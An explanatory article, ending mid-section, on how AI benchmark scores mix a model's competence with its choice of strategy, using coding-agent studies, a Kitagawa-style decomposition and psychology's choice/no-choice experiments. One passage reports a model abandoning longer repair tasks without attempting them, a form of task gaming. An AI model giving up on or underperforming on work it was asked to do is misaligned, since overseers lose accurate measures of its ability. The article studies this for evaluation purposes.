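# When AI Models Choose How Hard to Make a Task: Separating Competence from Strategy Choice in Evaluation Scores

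## How a model sets the difficulty of its own test

Evaluators measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a fixed rule for deciding whether an answer counts as a success. Companies use the scores to compare products, and forecasters use them to estimate what later models will be able to do. A benchmark fixes the task but usually lets the model choose its approach, including how much to attempt in one step, how long to reason before answering and which tools to use. The score therefore depends on both how demanding the chosen approach is and how well the model carries it out. Psychologists and economists encountered the same problem earlier when studying people who choose their own working speed or occupation.

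### One bug, different repairs

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave 20 models the same short Python function with a single off-by-one error in a boundary. Changing one line is enough to pass all five tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions, handling of missing values and a resampling step, and its version also passed all five tests. Each model repaired the function five times. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of lines a model inserted ranged from 2 to 60. Zhu and colleagues attribute this spread to the models rather than the task, because every model received the same input.

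Both kinds of repair passed here, so the choice did not affect the score. In larger programs, it can. The CORE-Bench benchmark asks an agent to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result from it. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and reads the result before issuing the next. When the paper's code would not run, some agents found the cause and made a targeted repair, while others rewrote the code from scratch. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the targeted repairs succeeded 95.2% of the time (269 cases) and the rewrites 67.8% (59 cases). On the 26 tasks where both occurred, the figures were 96% and 68%. Rewriting itself may not explain the whole gap, since an agent can turn to a rewrite after a targeted repair has already failed.

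In both benchmarks, the evaluators specified the task, the starting files and the test for success, but not the size of the repair.

### Three decisions left to the model

A model "chooses" an approach when its output determines something that an evaluator could have fixed beforehand. The term does not imply deliberation or intent.

Plan granularity is the amount of work a model puts into each planned step, ranging from small steps in a fine plan to large ones in a coarse plan. With a coarse plan, more can go wrong before the result is checked, and an error is harder to locate among sixty new lines than in one. But a fine plan needs more steps, each of which can fail, and the model may run out of time or fail to account for how the parts fit together. Whether smaller steps are safer depends on the task and the model.

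Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model writes before it answers or acts. Longer reasoning lets a model work through cases and catch mistakes, but also gives it more chances to stray from the problem. In *RELIC* (2025), a test of whether models can tell if a string of symbols obeys a grammar given in the prompt, the three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series often derived short strings rule by rule. As the strings grew longer, and the full derivations with them, all three shifted to invalid rules of thumb.

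Users and evaluators can control a model's reasoning with an effort setting or a token budget. An effort setting, such as low or high, steers the model toward less or more reasoning without fixing the length. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A lower setting also leads to fewer and terser tool calls. A token budget is a hard limit on the tokens a model may use. OpenAI warns developers that a run can hit such a limit during the hidden reasoning, before the model has written any visible answer, and advises them to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start out. Long reasoning on the same task is therefore riskier under a tight budget than under a loose one.

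According to Anthropic, the same effort level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while earlier Opus models default to high, so an evaluator who keeps the defaults compares the two generations at different levels. Changing the level can alter how a model approaches a task as well as how long it works. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that agents at higher effort checked their own work more and searched more often for existing answers.

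The remaining decision is how to use tools, which can affect whether an agent completes a task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared two agents on a task from *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The task was a one-line repair to the way Django, a framework for building websites, formats decimal numbers. The agents took almost the same number of actions, 37 and 36. The agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded after reading the code, reproducing the bug, making one edit and running several checks before submitting. The agent built on GPT-4 found the right file but failed after editing it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors and never running the project's tests.

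Both agents used the same scaffold, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and limits. This matters because the scaffold also affects which tools a model uses. Nadgir and colleagues observed Claude Opus 4.6 taking its answer from an image of a rendered figure in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 31% with another. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Parra and Xie (2026) describe evaluations in which a fixed scaffold, rather than the model, makes decisions critical to the outcome. A score from such a test reflects the scaffold designer's choices much more than the model's.

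### Competence, strategy choice and difficulty

A strategy is how a solver approaches a task, including the size of its planned steps, the length of its reasoning, and the tools it uses. Competence is the probability that the solver succeeds on a given task with a given strategy. Strategy choice is how often the solver picks each strategy on that task. One strategy is harder than another if the same solver, with its competence unchanged, succeeds less often using it on the same task.

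A strategy is harder in this sense if it gives the right answer less often, even if it takes less work. A rule of thumb can therefore be harder than a full derivation. A harder strategy can still be a sensible choice, because it may be faster or cheaper, or produce something that users value but the tests don't measure, such as the input checks in GPT-5.4's sixty lines.

Suppose model A fixes 90% of a set of bugs when it makes small repairs and 70% when it rewrites the code, while model B fixes 80% and 50%. Model A is more competent with either strategy. But if A always rewrites and B always makes small repairs, A scores 70% and B scores 80%, and a reader who compares only the scores will wrongly conclude that B is more competent.

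In real runs, competence and strategy choice are seldom so easy to separate. In the Django example, the 28 syntax errors look like low competence, while submitting without running the project's tests looks like strategy choice. We can't tell from a single failed run how much each contributed, because GPT-4 might have failed even with a careful workflow.

A task has some difficulty of its own, and a solver can add more. A bug may be hard because every repair requires rare knowledge, or because the solver does not take an easy route that exists. Evaluators have often used the size of the required repair to estimate a task's difficulty, but it is a poor measure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found twelve tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* that need at most ten changed lines in one file, that human annotators expected to take less than an hour, and that all 19 agents in the study failed. In one of them, a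 plotting library doubled a resolution value every time a user saved a figure and loaded it again. Resetting the value before saving takes three lines. The best agent instead edited four files in the part of the program that draws to the screen, trying to stop the doubling at its source. The task may be hard, since no agent in the study solved it, or it may be an easy task made hard by the choice of where to intervene. We cannot tell which, because the record contains no run in which an agent tried resetting the value before saving.

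The size of a solver's output is no better as a guide to difficulty. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding work on a numerical computing framework, failed patches changed more lines than successful ones for every agent except Claude 4.6. Codex 5.3 changed a median of 758 lines when it failed and 485 when it succeeded. Large failed patches could mean that the failed tasks required more code, or that the agent kept revising work that had gone wrong. Counting separate edits helps somewhat to distinguish the two. Codex 5.3 made a median of 13 edits when it failed and 5 when it succeeded, which suggests repeated revision. Claude 4.7 made slightly fewer edits when it failed, which fits better with tasks that needed larger changes from the start.

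### Why the records mislead

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both of the things being compared, so that they are correlated without one causing the other. For example, sicker patients take more medicine and die more often, but this does not show that the medicine kills them. In records of AI runs, the confounder is task difficulty, as sickness is in the medical example.

The clearest case comes from the 9,374 runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção collected. When they compared each agent's failures with its own successes, the failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by between 14% and 112%. Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so this pattern doesn't show that long runs are a bad sign or that evaluators should cut them short. When the researchers instead compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed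 runs. But agents that succeed on a task that others fail tend to be stronger, and they may take more steps for reasons unrelated to that task, so neither comparison controls for both the task and the agent.

The study also found that the six agents it examined closely hardly adjusted their habits to the size of the repair. On every task, one built on Claude 3 Opus began editing at once, and one built on Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. If an agent nearly always works in one way, we can learn almost nothing from its runs about how it would do working another way, however many runs there are.

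All of this evidence comes from a free-choice condition, in which the solver picks its own strategy. In an assigned condition, the experimenter fixes the strategy or a resource such as the number of tokens. If the experimenter decides which solvers make small repairs and which rewrite, the difficulty of the task can no longer influence that decision, and a difference in success is much easier to interpret.

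Zhu and colleagues came close to an assigned condition by adding one clause to the prompt. On 400 small repair tasks, they first asked models to fix the function, then repeated the request with an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. This instruction requested a strategy but didn't enforce it. The average excess edit fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale where zero means no more change than the bug required. The share of repairs that passed rose by a modest 2.3 percentage points. That gain may not all come from smaller edits, because the instruction also revealed that most of the existing code was sound.

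Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, propose standardising the scaffold and the computing environment. They compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that only the wing differs between runs. Standardising would remove an important source of confounding, but two models with the same scaffold, tools and prompts can still plan in steps of different sizes, as the two agents on the Django bug did.

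### Two questions and a conjecture

Can evaluators separate competence from strategy choice in a score, and what evidence would they need? Does the separation matter for forecasts? It could, because scores would understate newer models' gains in competence if those models also moved to harder strategies, and overstate the gains if they became more cautious. A forecaster who extends a line through past scores assumes, usually without saying so, that the mix of strategies will keep changing as it has.

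The first of these scenarios depends on the conjecture that stronger models choose harder strategies. This is somewhat plausible, since a solver that rarely makes mistakes loses less by taking large steps. But it still needs testing, and the evidence so far is mixed.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured what share of the code in 18 recent models' successful patches was needed to pass the tests. On *SWE-bench Verified*, this share had no clear relation to how many tasks a model solved (a rank correlation of -0.10, where zero means no relation). On *DeepSWE*, a set of 113 longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (-0.59). The *DeepSWE* result fits the conjecture only loosely, because unneeded code is not the same as a harder strategy, and a study of successful patches cannot show whether the extra code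 makes failure more likely.

Other findings suggest the opposite. Among the 19 agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that read more before their first edit solved more tasks, as did those that spent more of their steps on checks. The strongest agents in that sample seem to be the careful ones, although their care may be part of why they rank as strongest.

Two studies let models choose their task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, then had them do the version they chose. More capable models were more likely to choose the short version of tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, and capable reasoning models were also more likely to choose the long version of creative ones. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026)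 used a game about brewing potions, in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured simple two-ingredient goals more than human players did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as the humans did. A preference for easy goals may not carry over to benchmarks, where the task is fixed and the model can choose only how to do it.

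## How strategy choice and competence combine in one score

A benchmark score averages a solver's results over tasks. On each task it also averages, less visibly, over the strategies the solver might use. Suppose a solver picks strategy s on task t with probability q(s, t) and then succeeds with probability p(s, t). Its strategy choice is q, and its competence is p. If the benchmark has N tasks that count equally, the expected score S is

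S = (1/N) × Σₜ Σₛ q(s, t) × p(s, t)

The inner sum is over the strategies available on a task, and the outer sum is over the tasks. The choice of strategy, given by q, affects the score only on tasks where some strategies succeed more often than others.

The table below gives an invented example with two strategies, in which every task is alike.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the easy strategy | 80% | 85% |
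| Success with the hard strategy | 30% | 50% |
| How often it picks the hard strategy | 10% | 60% |
| Score | 75% | 64% |

Model A scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75, and model B scores 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 50 = 64. B does better than A with both strategies, but its overall score is 11 points lower.

### Splitting the gap in two

Demographers face the same arithmetic in death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country, even if its people are less likely to die at every age. In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a difference into a part due to the rates within each group and a part due to the mix of groups. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published regression-based versions in 1973. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods give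 identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. A benchmark on which each run passes or fails using one of a few strategies meets these conditions, so Kitagawa's simpler arithmetic is enough, and it requires only each strategy's pass rate and share of runs, not the individual results.

On one task, strategy s contributes qB × pB to model B's score and qA × pA to model A's. We can rewrite the difference between these products as

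qB pB − qA pA = ½(qA + qB)(pB − pA) + ½(pA + pB)(qB − qA)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms qA pB and qB pA cancel. The competence part of the gap is the sum of ½(qA + qB)(pB − pA) over the strategies, which weights the difference in success rates on each strategy by how often the two models use it on average. The choice part is the sum of ½(pA + pB)(qB − qA), which weights the difference in how often the models use each strategy by their average success rate with it. With several tasks, we compute both parts for each task and then average them across tasks.

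In the example, the competence part is 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 20 = +10.25 points in B's favour. The choice part is −0.5 × 82.5 + 0.5 × 40 = −21.25 points. The two parts sum to the gap of −11 points.

Averaging the two models' weights is a convention, and other weights give different figures. If we weight the difference in competence by A's mix of strategies, competence accounts for 6.5 points and choice for −17.5. With B's mix, the figures are 14 and −25. Kitagawa also described a version with a separate interaction term, which here gives 6.5 points for competence, −25 for choice and +7.5 for the interaction. The interaction is positive because B's advantage is largest on the strategy it uses more than A does. The averaged version splits the interaction equally between competence and choice. In this example, competence favours B and choice favours A whichever weights we use. With smaller differences,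 the sign of either part could depend on the convention, so evaluators should report which one they used.

### A model of step size

Most strategy choices involve more than two options. Plan granularity, for example, varies continuously, and a simple mathematical model illustrates how it could affect a score. The model's equation and numbers are assumptions rather than measurements.

Suppose a job involves an amount of work L, which a solver divides into steps of size c, so that it takes L/c steps. Each step carries a fixed risk h, from such things as losing track of the plan between steps, and a further risk λc², which quadruples when the step doubles in size. The total risk is then (L/c) × (λc² + h) = L(λc + h/c), and the probability of finishing without an error is

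P = exp(−L(λc + h/c))

Larger steps raise the λc term and lower the h/c term. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to c, λ − h/c², equals zero, so the best step size is √(h/λ).

When L = 10 and h = 0.01, Model A, with λ = 0.01, does best with steps of size 1, scoring 82%. Model B has λ = 0.005, so it makes half as many of the errors that grow with step size. It scores 86% with steps of size 1 but only 80% with steps of size 4, where A would score 65%. B is more competent at both sizes, but A gets the higher score if A takes steps of size 1 and B takes steps of size 4.

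B's best step size is about 1.4, where it scores 87%, so halving λ justifies steps about 40% larger, not four times as large. B stays ahead of A until its steps exceed about 3.4. It would also fall behind with steps below about 0.6, because the fixed risks would add up.

The formula for the best step size only partly supports the conjecture that stronger models choose harder strategies. A model that improves by lowering λ should take larger steps, but one that improves by lowering h, for example by keeping better track of its plan, should take smaller ones. Either improvement raises the score at the best step size, exp(−2L√(λh)), so a falling score would need another explanation.

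### What a record of free choices leaves out

The examples stated how often each model succeeds with each strategy. An evaluator who lets models choose freely can observe q directly but sees p only for the strategies a model picked. Model A uses the hard strategy only a tenth of the time, so 100 runs would include about ten hard attempts. The estimate of its 30% success rate would then have a standard error of 14 points, which more runs would reduce.

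They would not fix selection bias. Suppose 40% of the bugs in a benchmark are simple and 60% are tangled. B makes small repairs to the simple bugs and succeeds 85% of the time, and it rewrites the code for the tangled ones and succeeds 50% of the time. These results match B's column in the table. Tangled bugs may be so hard that B would fix only half of them with either strategy, in which case telling B to make small repairs everywhere would leave its score at 64%. Or rewriting may cause all the extra failures, in which case small repairs everywhere would raise its score to 85%. The results fit both explanations equally well. Comparing strategies task by task does not help either, because B never uses both on the same bug.

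The decomposition has the same weakness. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a British study that applies the method to gaps between ethnic groups and between men and women, notes that the method assumes no causal order among the variables, and that the part attributed to differing rates also includes the effects of anything unobserved. The −21.25 points measure the effect of strategy choice only if each model would have had the same success rates when someone else assigned the strategy.

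Gill and Qiao (2026) faced this problem when studying people in *Choosing Complexity*. They gave 307 students two pairs of rule-following tasks and asked them to choose the simpler or more complex task in each pair, paying more for success on the complex one. Each student attempted only the chosen task. Students who chose the complex task may have had an unmeasured knack for it, so their success rate could overstate how well an average student would do. Gill and Qiao therefore estimated choice and success together, allowing for a hidden trait that affects both. They could do this for only one pair because nearly everyone who chose the simpler task in the other pair succeeded, leaving too little variation in the results.

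*Sample-Efficient Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias* (Gaitonde and Mossel, 2024) explains that the same bias arises when people choose the occupation that suits them or doctors choose a treatment to suit the patient. Economists developed the Roy and Heckman models to deal with it. Psychologists addressed it more directly with the choice/no-choice method, in which people solve some problems with a strategy they choose and others with an assigned one.

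### How could a better model lose?

A solver that aims for the highest score and judges its chances correctly will use the strategy most likely to succeed on each task, so giving it another option cannot lower its score. If solver B succeeds at least as often as solver A with every strategy, B can copy A's choices and do at least as well. Gill and Qiao use this argument to prove that people's expected payoff rises with their ability when they choose optimally.

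The argument is sound, and it is the main objection to drawing strong conclusions from the examples above. B can score 64% only by passing up the 85% it would get from always using the easy strategy. To do that, B must misjudge its chances, pursue something other than the score, or follow habits from training that serve neither the score nor any other goal.

There is plenty of evidence that models misjudge their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate how likely coding agents built on the same models were to complete each of 100 software tasks. After reviewing the finished code, GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average estimate of 73% when the true success rate was 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when it was 22%. Before work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish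 likely successes from likely failures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%.

Overconfidence alone, however, does not lead a solver to the wrong strategy. If B overrates both of its strategies by 20 points, it still ranks the easy one higher and picks it. To prefer the hard one for the sake of the score, it would have to overrate that one by at least 35 points more than the easy one. Models' estimates tend to rank tasks in roughly the right order. A conjecture that ChatGPT later resolved had a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than one it did not resolve, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Blind Spots*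 (2026), which tested models on command-line tasks, every model lowered its estimates on the harder of two benchmarks, but by slightly too little. Overconfidence therefore grew by 2 to 3 points, far short of 35. These studies asked models to judge separate tasks, and errors might be larger when models compare two strategies for one task.

Overconfidence does more damage when the harder option also pays more, because a model may then be trying to maximize its earnings instead of its score. In one of Gill and Qiao's pairs, success on the simpler task paid $6.50, success on the complex one paid $11, and failure on either paid $1. With those payments, our invented Model A would average $5.40 on the easy option and $4.00 on the hard one, while Model B would average about $5.68 and $6.00. The best choice for earnings is therefore the easy option for A and the hard one for B. If both chose that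 way, A would succeed 80% of the time and B 50%. B would earn more on average, but an evaluator who counted only successes would rank it far below A.

Under the same payments, uniform overconfidence can lead to a worse choice. If A overestimated its chance of success on both options by 30 percentage points, capped at 100%, it would expect $6.50 from the easy option and $7.00 from the hard one. It would then choose the hard one and earn $4.00 on average instead of $5.40. About 80% of the students chose the option with the higher expected payoff, and nearly all the rest erred as A did, by choosing a task that was too complex. Among students of the same measured ability, the more overconfident were more likely to choose the complex task.

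A benchmark normally gives one point for any success, so a model that aimed only at the score would have no such reason to choose the harder option. But developers also train models to work quickly and cheaply and to produce results that users like. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) defines the value of a strategy as the expected worth of its result minus a penalty for the time it takes. Suppose a full derivation succeeds 90% of the time and takes ten minutes, while a rule of thumb succeeds 80% of the time and takes one. If the penalty is 2 points per minute, the derivation is worth 70 and the rule of thumb 78. A solver then has good reason to pick the rule of thumb, even though doing so lowers its score by 10 points. Lieder and Griffiths add that choosing also takes time, and that a complete comparison of strategies would usually take longer than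 carrying out the most accurate one.

Habit is harder to establish, because almost any puzzling choice could instead serve a goal nobody has identified. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that how often a strategy appears in solutions is an unreliable guide to whether a model can use it successfully. We would not expect this if models chose strategies for the sake of the score, because they would then mostly use the ones they carry out best. But *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) found that as logic puzzles grew, models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families switched to a method that ruled out possibilities trial by trial, as did models without special training in reasoning. The models therefore adapted, but less reliably than the ideal chooser in the objection, since puzzle size only partly predicted which method they used.

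An experiment in the forum post *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* shows how easily a model's choice of strategy can change while its competence stays the same. As a repair task got longer, the model gave up earlier and often attempted nothing. Telling it that progress could earn partial credit turned many of these abandoned runs into real attempts. None of these attempts completed the task, so giving up would not have lowered the model's score on a pass-or-fail benchmark and may even have been the efficient choice.

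Of the three explanations, misjudgement has the most direct support. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, selected so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. This experiment also tested whether models chose to attempt a task, not how they chose to do it.

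It is less clear whether the problem will persist as models improve. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose among Claude models but showed no trend among GPT or Llama models. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its results on programming tasks, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. A model that underestimates itself might choose strategies that are too easy.

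Training for success may not be enough to correct such errors. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on simulated household tasks and measured how well its early confidence separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rewarding the model for completing tasks and for stating its confidence in the right format raised this score by only 0.019. Adding a reward for accurate confidence produced gains of 0.048 to 0.101. Frontier models' training is much longer and more varied, so the result may not carry over to them.

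None of these studies shows a more competent model scoring below a weaker one because of the strategies it chose. Such a reversal is possible given their results, but one as large as the 11 points in our first example would require a model that chooses strategies unusually badly or is strongly influenced by some other goal.

### Does choosing well count as capability?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that B is not the better model. On this view, if B keeps picking a strategy that usually fails, it is worse at the task, and 64% is a fair measure of how good it is.

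There is a good case for including strategy choice in an account of what a solver can do, because different problems call for different strategies and recognising which is which takes skill. Suppose small repairs fix 90% of one half of the bugs in a benchmark and 40% of the other half, while rewrites fix 50% of the first half and 80% of the second. A model that always uses the same strategy scores 65%, whichever it uses. A model with the same competence that matches the strategy to the bug scores 85%. Lieder and Griffiths treat this matching as something people learn. Children choose better strategies for mental arithmetic as they gain experience, and adults can adapt within minutes how they choose between investments.

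On the other hand, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. This sense of "competence" is broader than success with a given strategy, but the same reasoning applies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she does not follow the wording of the question. Her failure does not prove that she lacks the understanding, just as B's low score does not prove that it cannot fix the bugs. Strategy choice can also be much easier to change than competence. In Zhu and colleagues' bug-repair experiment, adding one clause to the prompt made models edit less.

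Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. This does not settle which success rate measures B's capability, because it leaves open what B is trying to do. B succeeds 64% of the time if it is trying to fix the bug by whatever means it selects, and 85% if it is trying to fix it with a small repair.

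Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask who will choose the strategy when the model is in use. A customer who will let the model choose should look at the free-choice score and prefer A. Success rates measured separately for each strategy could mislead this customer. Something similar happens with software that selects an algorithm for each problem. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) reports that, on all five benchmarks tested, systems that broke this selection into smaller decisions looked better when researchers scored the parts separately than when they ran the whole system.

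A company that writes the plan itself and uses the model only to carry it out should look at success with that plan and prefer B. The same goes for anyone who wants to know whether a model can do a job the way people do it, rather than whether it can find some way to do it.

Developers need to see strategy choice and competence separately, because the remedies differ. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can plan a statistical analysis of cause and effect, scores the choice of method separately from the details. On 67 questions that called for comparing changes over time between groups, GPT-5.3 named the right method 94% of the time but specified the whole analysis correctly only 59.7% of the time. Teaching it to choose methods better would do little to raise its score on those questions.

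A safety tester who wants to know what a determined user could get out of a model needs the success rate of its best strategy, because that user can ask the model to use that strategy. B's best strategy succeeds 85% of the time, which is 21 points above its free-choice score. Forecasters need to track strategy choice and competence separately over time, because a new default setting can change one overnight without affecting the other.

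## Psychology experiments that separate choosing a strategy from carrying it out

To tell a change in strategy choice from a change in competence, an evaluator needs success rates for strategies the solver would not have picked. Psychologists measure these in people by first letting them choose a strategy and then telling them which one to use. Siegler and Lemaire (1997) introduced this design, called the choice/no-choice method, in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*.

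Each participant first works through a set of problems in a free-choice condition, picking a strategy for each problem while the experimenter records the choice. The participant then works through the same problems, or closely matched ones, in several assigned conditions, one for each strategy, and must use the assigned strategy on every problem, including those it suits badly. Since everyone uses every strategy on every problem, a strategy can't look good merely because people save it for easy problems or because skilled people prefer it.

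Siegler and Lemaire ran three experiments in which 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds multiplied multidigit numbers in their heads, with a calculator, or with pencil and paper. In both age groups, a strategy's advantage in speed and accuracy on a given problem best predicted how often people chose it. Features of the problem also had an independent influence, so speed and accuracy do not fully explain the choices. People performed better when they could choose a strategy than when they could not, which suggests they matched strategies to problems with some success.

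### How free choice distorts the averages

A Dutch experiment on division shows how large the distortion can be. In *Solving multiplication and division problems*, Fagginger Auer (2016) tested 162 sixth graders from 25 schools on eight problems, including 47 ÷ 2 and 308 ÷ 14. The pupils first chose for each problem whether to write down their calculations. They then solved one matched set entirely in their heads and another entirely in writing. The order of these two sets varied between pupils.

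| | Mental | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, free choice | 60% | 66% |
| Correct answers, assigned | 53% | 66% |
| Seconds per problem, free choice | 27 | 59 |
| Seconds per problem, assigned | 46 | 52 |

Mental calculation was 6 points less accurate than written calculation and took less than half as long when pupils could choose their method. When they had no choice, the accuracy gap was 13 points and most of the time saving disappeared. Pupils who could choose had used mental calculation mostly on problems that suited it, including 56% of problems like 47 ÷ 2 compared with 18% of problems like 308 ÷ 14. The free-choice results alone would therefore have understated the risk of mental calculation and greatly overstated its speed.

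The assigned conditions also show what would happen if a teacher banned mental calculation. Free choices could not reveal this kind of effect for the invented model B, which rewrote only tangled bugs. When free to choose, pupils calculated mentally on 29% of the problems, which puts their overall accuracy at about 64%. When they had to use written calculation, it was 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the effect depended on ability. On problems they had chosen to do mentally, pupils below the national median in mathematics went from 40% correct to 50% when they had to write. Pupils above the median did no better in writing (69%, compared with 73% mentally) and took nearly twice as long.

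Choices like these may have affected national results. Between 1997 and 2004, Dutch pupils in national assessments used traditional long division less, answered more often without writing anything down, and did much worse on division. Fagginger Auer connects these changes, which would mean that part of the decline came from pupils' choice of method rather than from a loss of skill in either method. The experiment gives this only modest support, since requiring written work recovered about 2 points overall. But pupils in the experiment were tested one at a time in a quiet room, where they may have chosen more carefully than in a national test.

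### Four measures of strategy use

Lemaire and Siegler had already proposed four measures of strategy use in 1995, calling them repertoire, frequency, efficiency and adaptivity. The choice/no-choice method measures all four.

Repertoire is the set of strategies a person uses, and frequency is how often the person uses each one. Researchers measure both in the free-choice condition. Frequency corresponds to strategy choice, the q in the formula for a benchmark score. Efficiency is how quickly and accurately a person carries out each strategy, which researchers measure in the assigned conditions. The accuracy part corresponds to competence, the p in the formula. Adaptivity is how well a person's choices fit the problems, given the person's efficiency with each strategy. Computing it requires results from both the free-choice and the assigned conditions.

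*Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence* (Luwel and Verschaffel, 2008) describes an experiment in which people had to say how many squares in a 7-by-7 grid contained a coloured block. Participants could count the blocks, or count the empty squares and subtract their number from 49. Subtraction takes more steps, but it saves time when the grid is nearly full.

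As the number of blocks rises, counting them takes longer and subtraction takes less time. To measure adaptivity, the researchers fitted a straight line to each participant's times in each assigned condition. The two lines cross at the number of blocks where that person would do best to switch to subtraction. The researchers then measured how far this point was from where the person actually switched in the free-choice condition. Someone who switches at 27 blocks has chosen well if the lines cross at 28, and less well if they cross at 32.

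| | Third graders (25) | Sixth graders (20) | University students (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used both strategies, free choice | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Grids solved by subtraction, free choice | 12% | 33% | 36% |
| Seconds per grid, subtraction assigned | 21.4 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| Average error in blocks, subtraction assigned | 1.87 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Distance from best switching point, in blocks | 10.7 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

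An overall score would have shown only that older participants did better. The separate measures show that university students subtracted about as often as sixth graders but were much better at subtracting and at judging when to do it. All three groups switched too late on average. Third graders who used both strategies switched at about 40 blocks when 30 would have been best, and university students switched at about 30 when 27 would have been best.

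A second experiment used the same grids with 120 Greek pupils in their first year of secondary school, divided equally into groups with low, average and high IQ scores. At the start, the low group used subtraction on 0% of the grids, the average group on 25% and the high group on 56%. These results don't clearly support the conjecture that more capable solvers choose harder strategies, because subtraction is not always harder, despite its extra steps. On nearly full grids it gives faster and more accurate answers, so the abler pupils had adopted a more demanding procedure that could raise their scores.

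The experiment also showed that pupils' choices can change quickly. After every grid, half of each group learned whether they had picked the right strategy, and the other half learned only how far off their answer was. Within that session, all the low-IQ pupils who received feedback on their choices began using both strategies, compared with 60% of those who received feedback only on their answers.

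Two people can use a strategy equally often but differ in adaptivity, which is how well they match strategies to problems. In *Adults' age-related differences in adaptivity of strategy choices*, Lemaire, Arnaud and Lecacheur found that young and older adults had similar preferences among strategies for estimating products such as 43 × 78, but the older adults matched them to the problems less well. When Imbo and Vandierendonck loaded people's working memory during simple sums, the load affected how people carried out their strategies but had no observed effect on which ones they chose. In *The Effect of Central Executive Load on Fourth and Sixth Graders' Use of Arithmetic Strategies*, however, a similar load did affect how often children chose the better strategy for an estimate.

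Researchers disagree most about how to compute adaptivity. Some studies, such as *Age-Related Differences of Individuals' Arithmetic Strategy Utilization*, count how often people choose the strategy that was fastest in the assigned conditions. Fagginger Auer scored the division pupils problem by problem. If a pupil had solved a problem correctly with only one of the two assigned strategies, choosing that strategy on the matched problem counted as adaptive; if both had worked, choosing the faster one did. Fagginger Auer did not score the 34% of cases in which neither had worked. Of the remaining choices, 62% were adaptive, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

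Some of the other 38% must be noise. Suppose a pupil solves 70% of problems in writing and 54% mentally, the study's estimated averages, and sensibly always writes. If the results on matched problems are independent, then in about a third of the cases where only one strategy worked, that strategy will be mental calculation. The scoring will then mark the pupil's sensible choice as a mistake. Pupils may also have accepted a greater risk of error to finish sooner, a trade-off that psychologists model separately.

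### Choosing whether to use an aid

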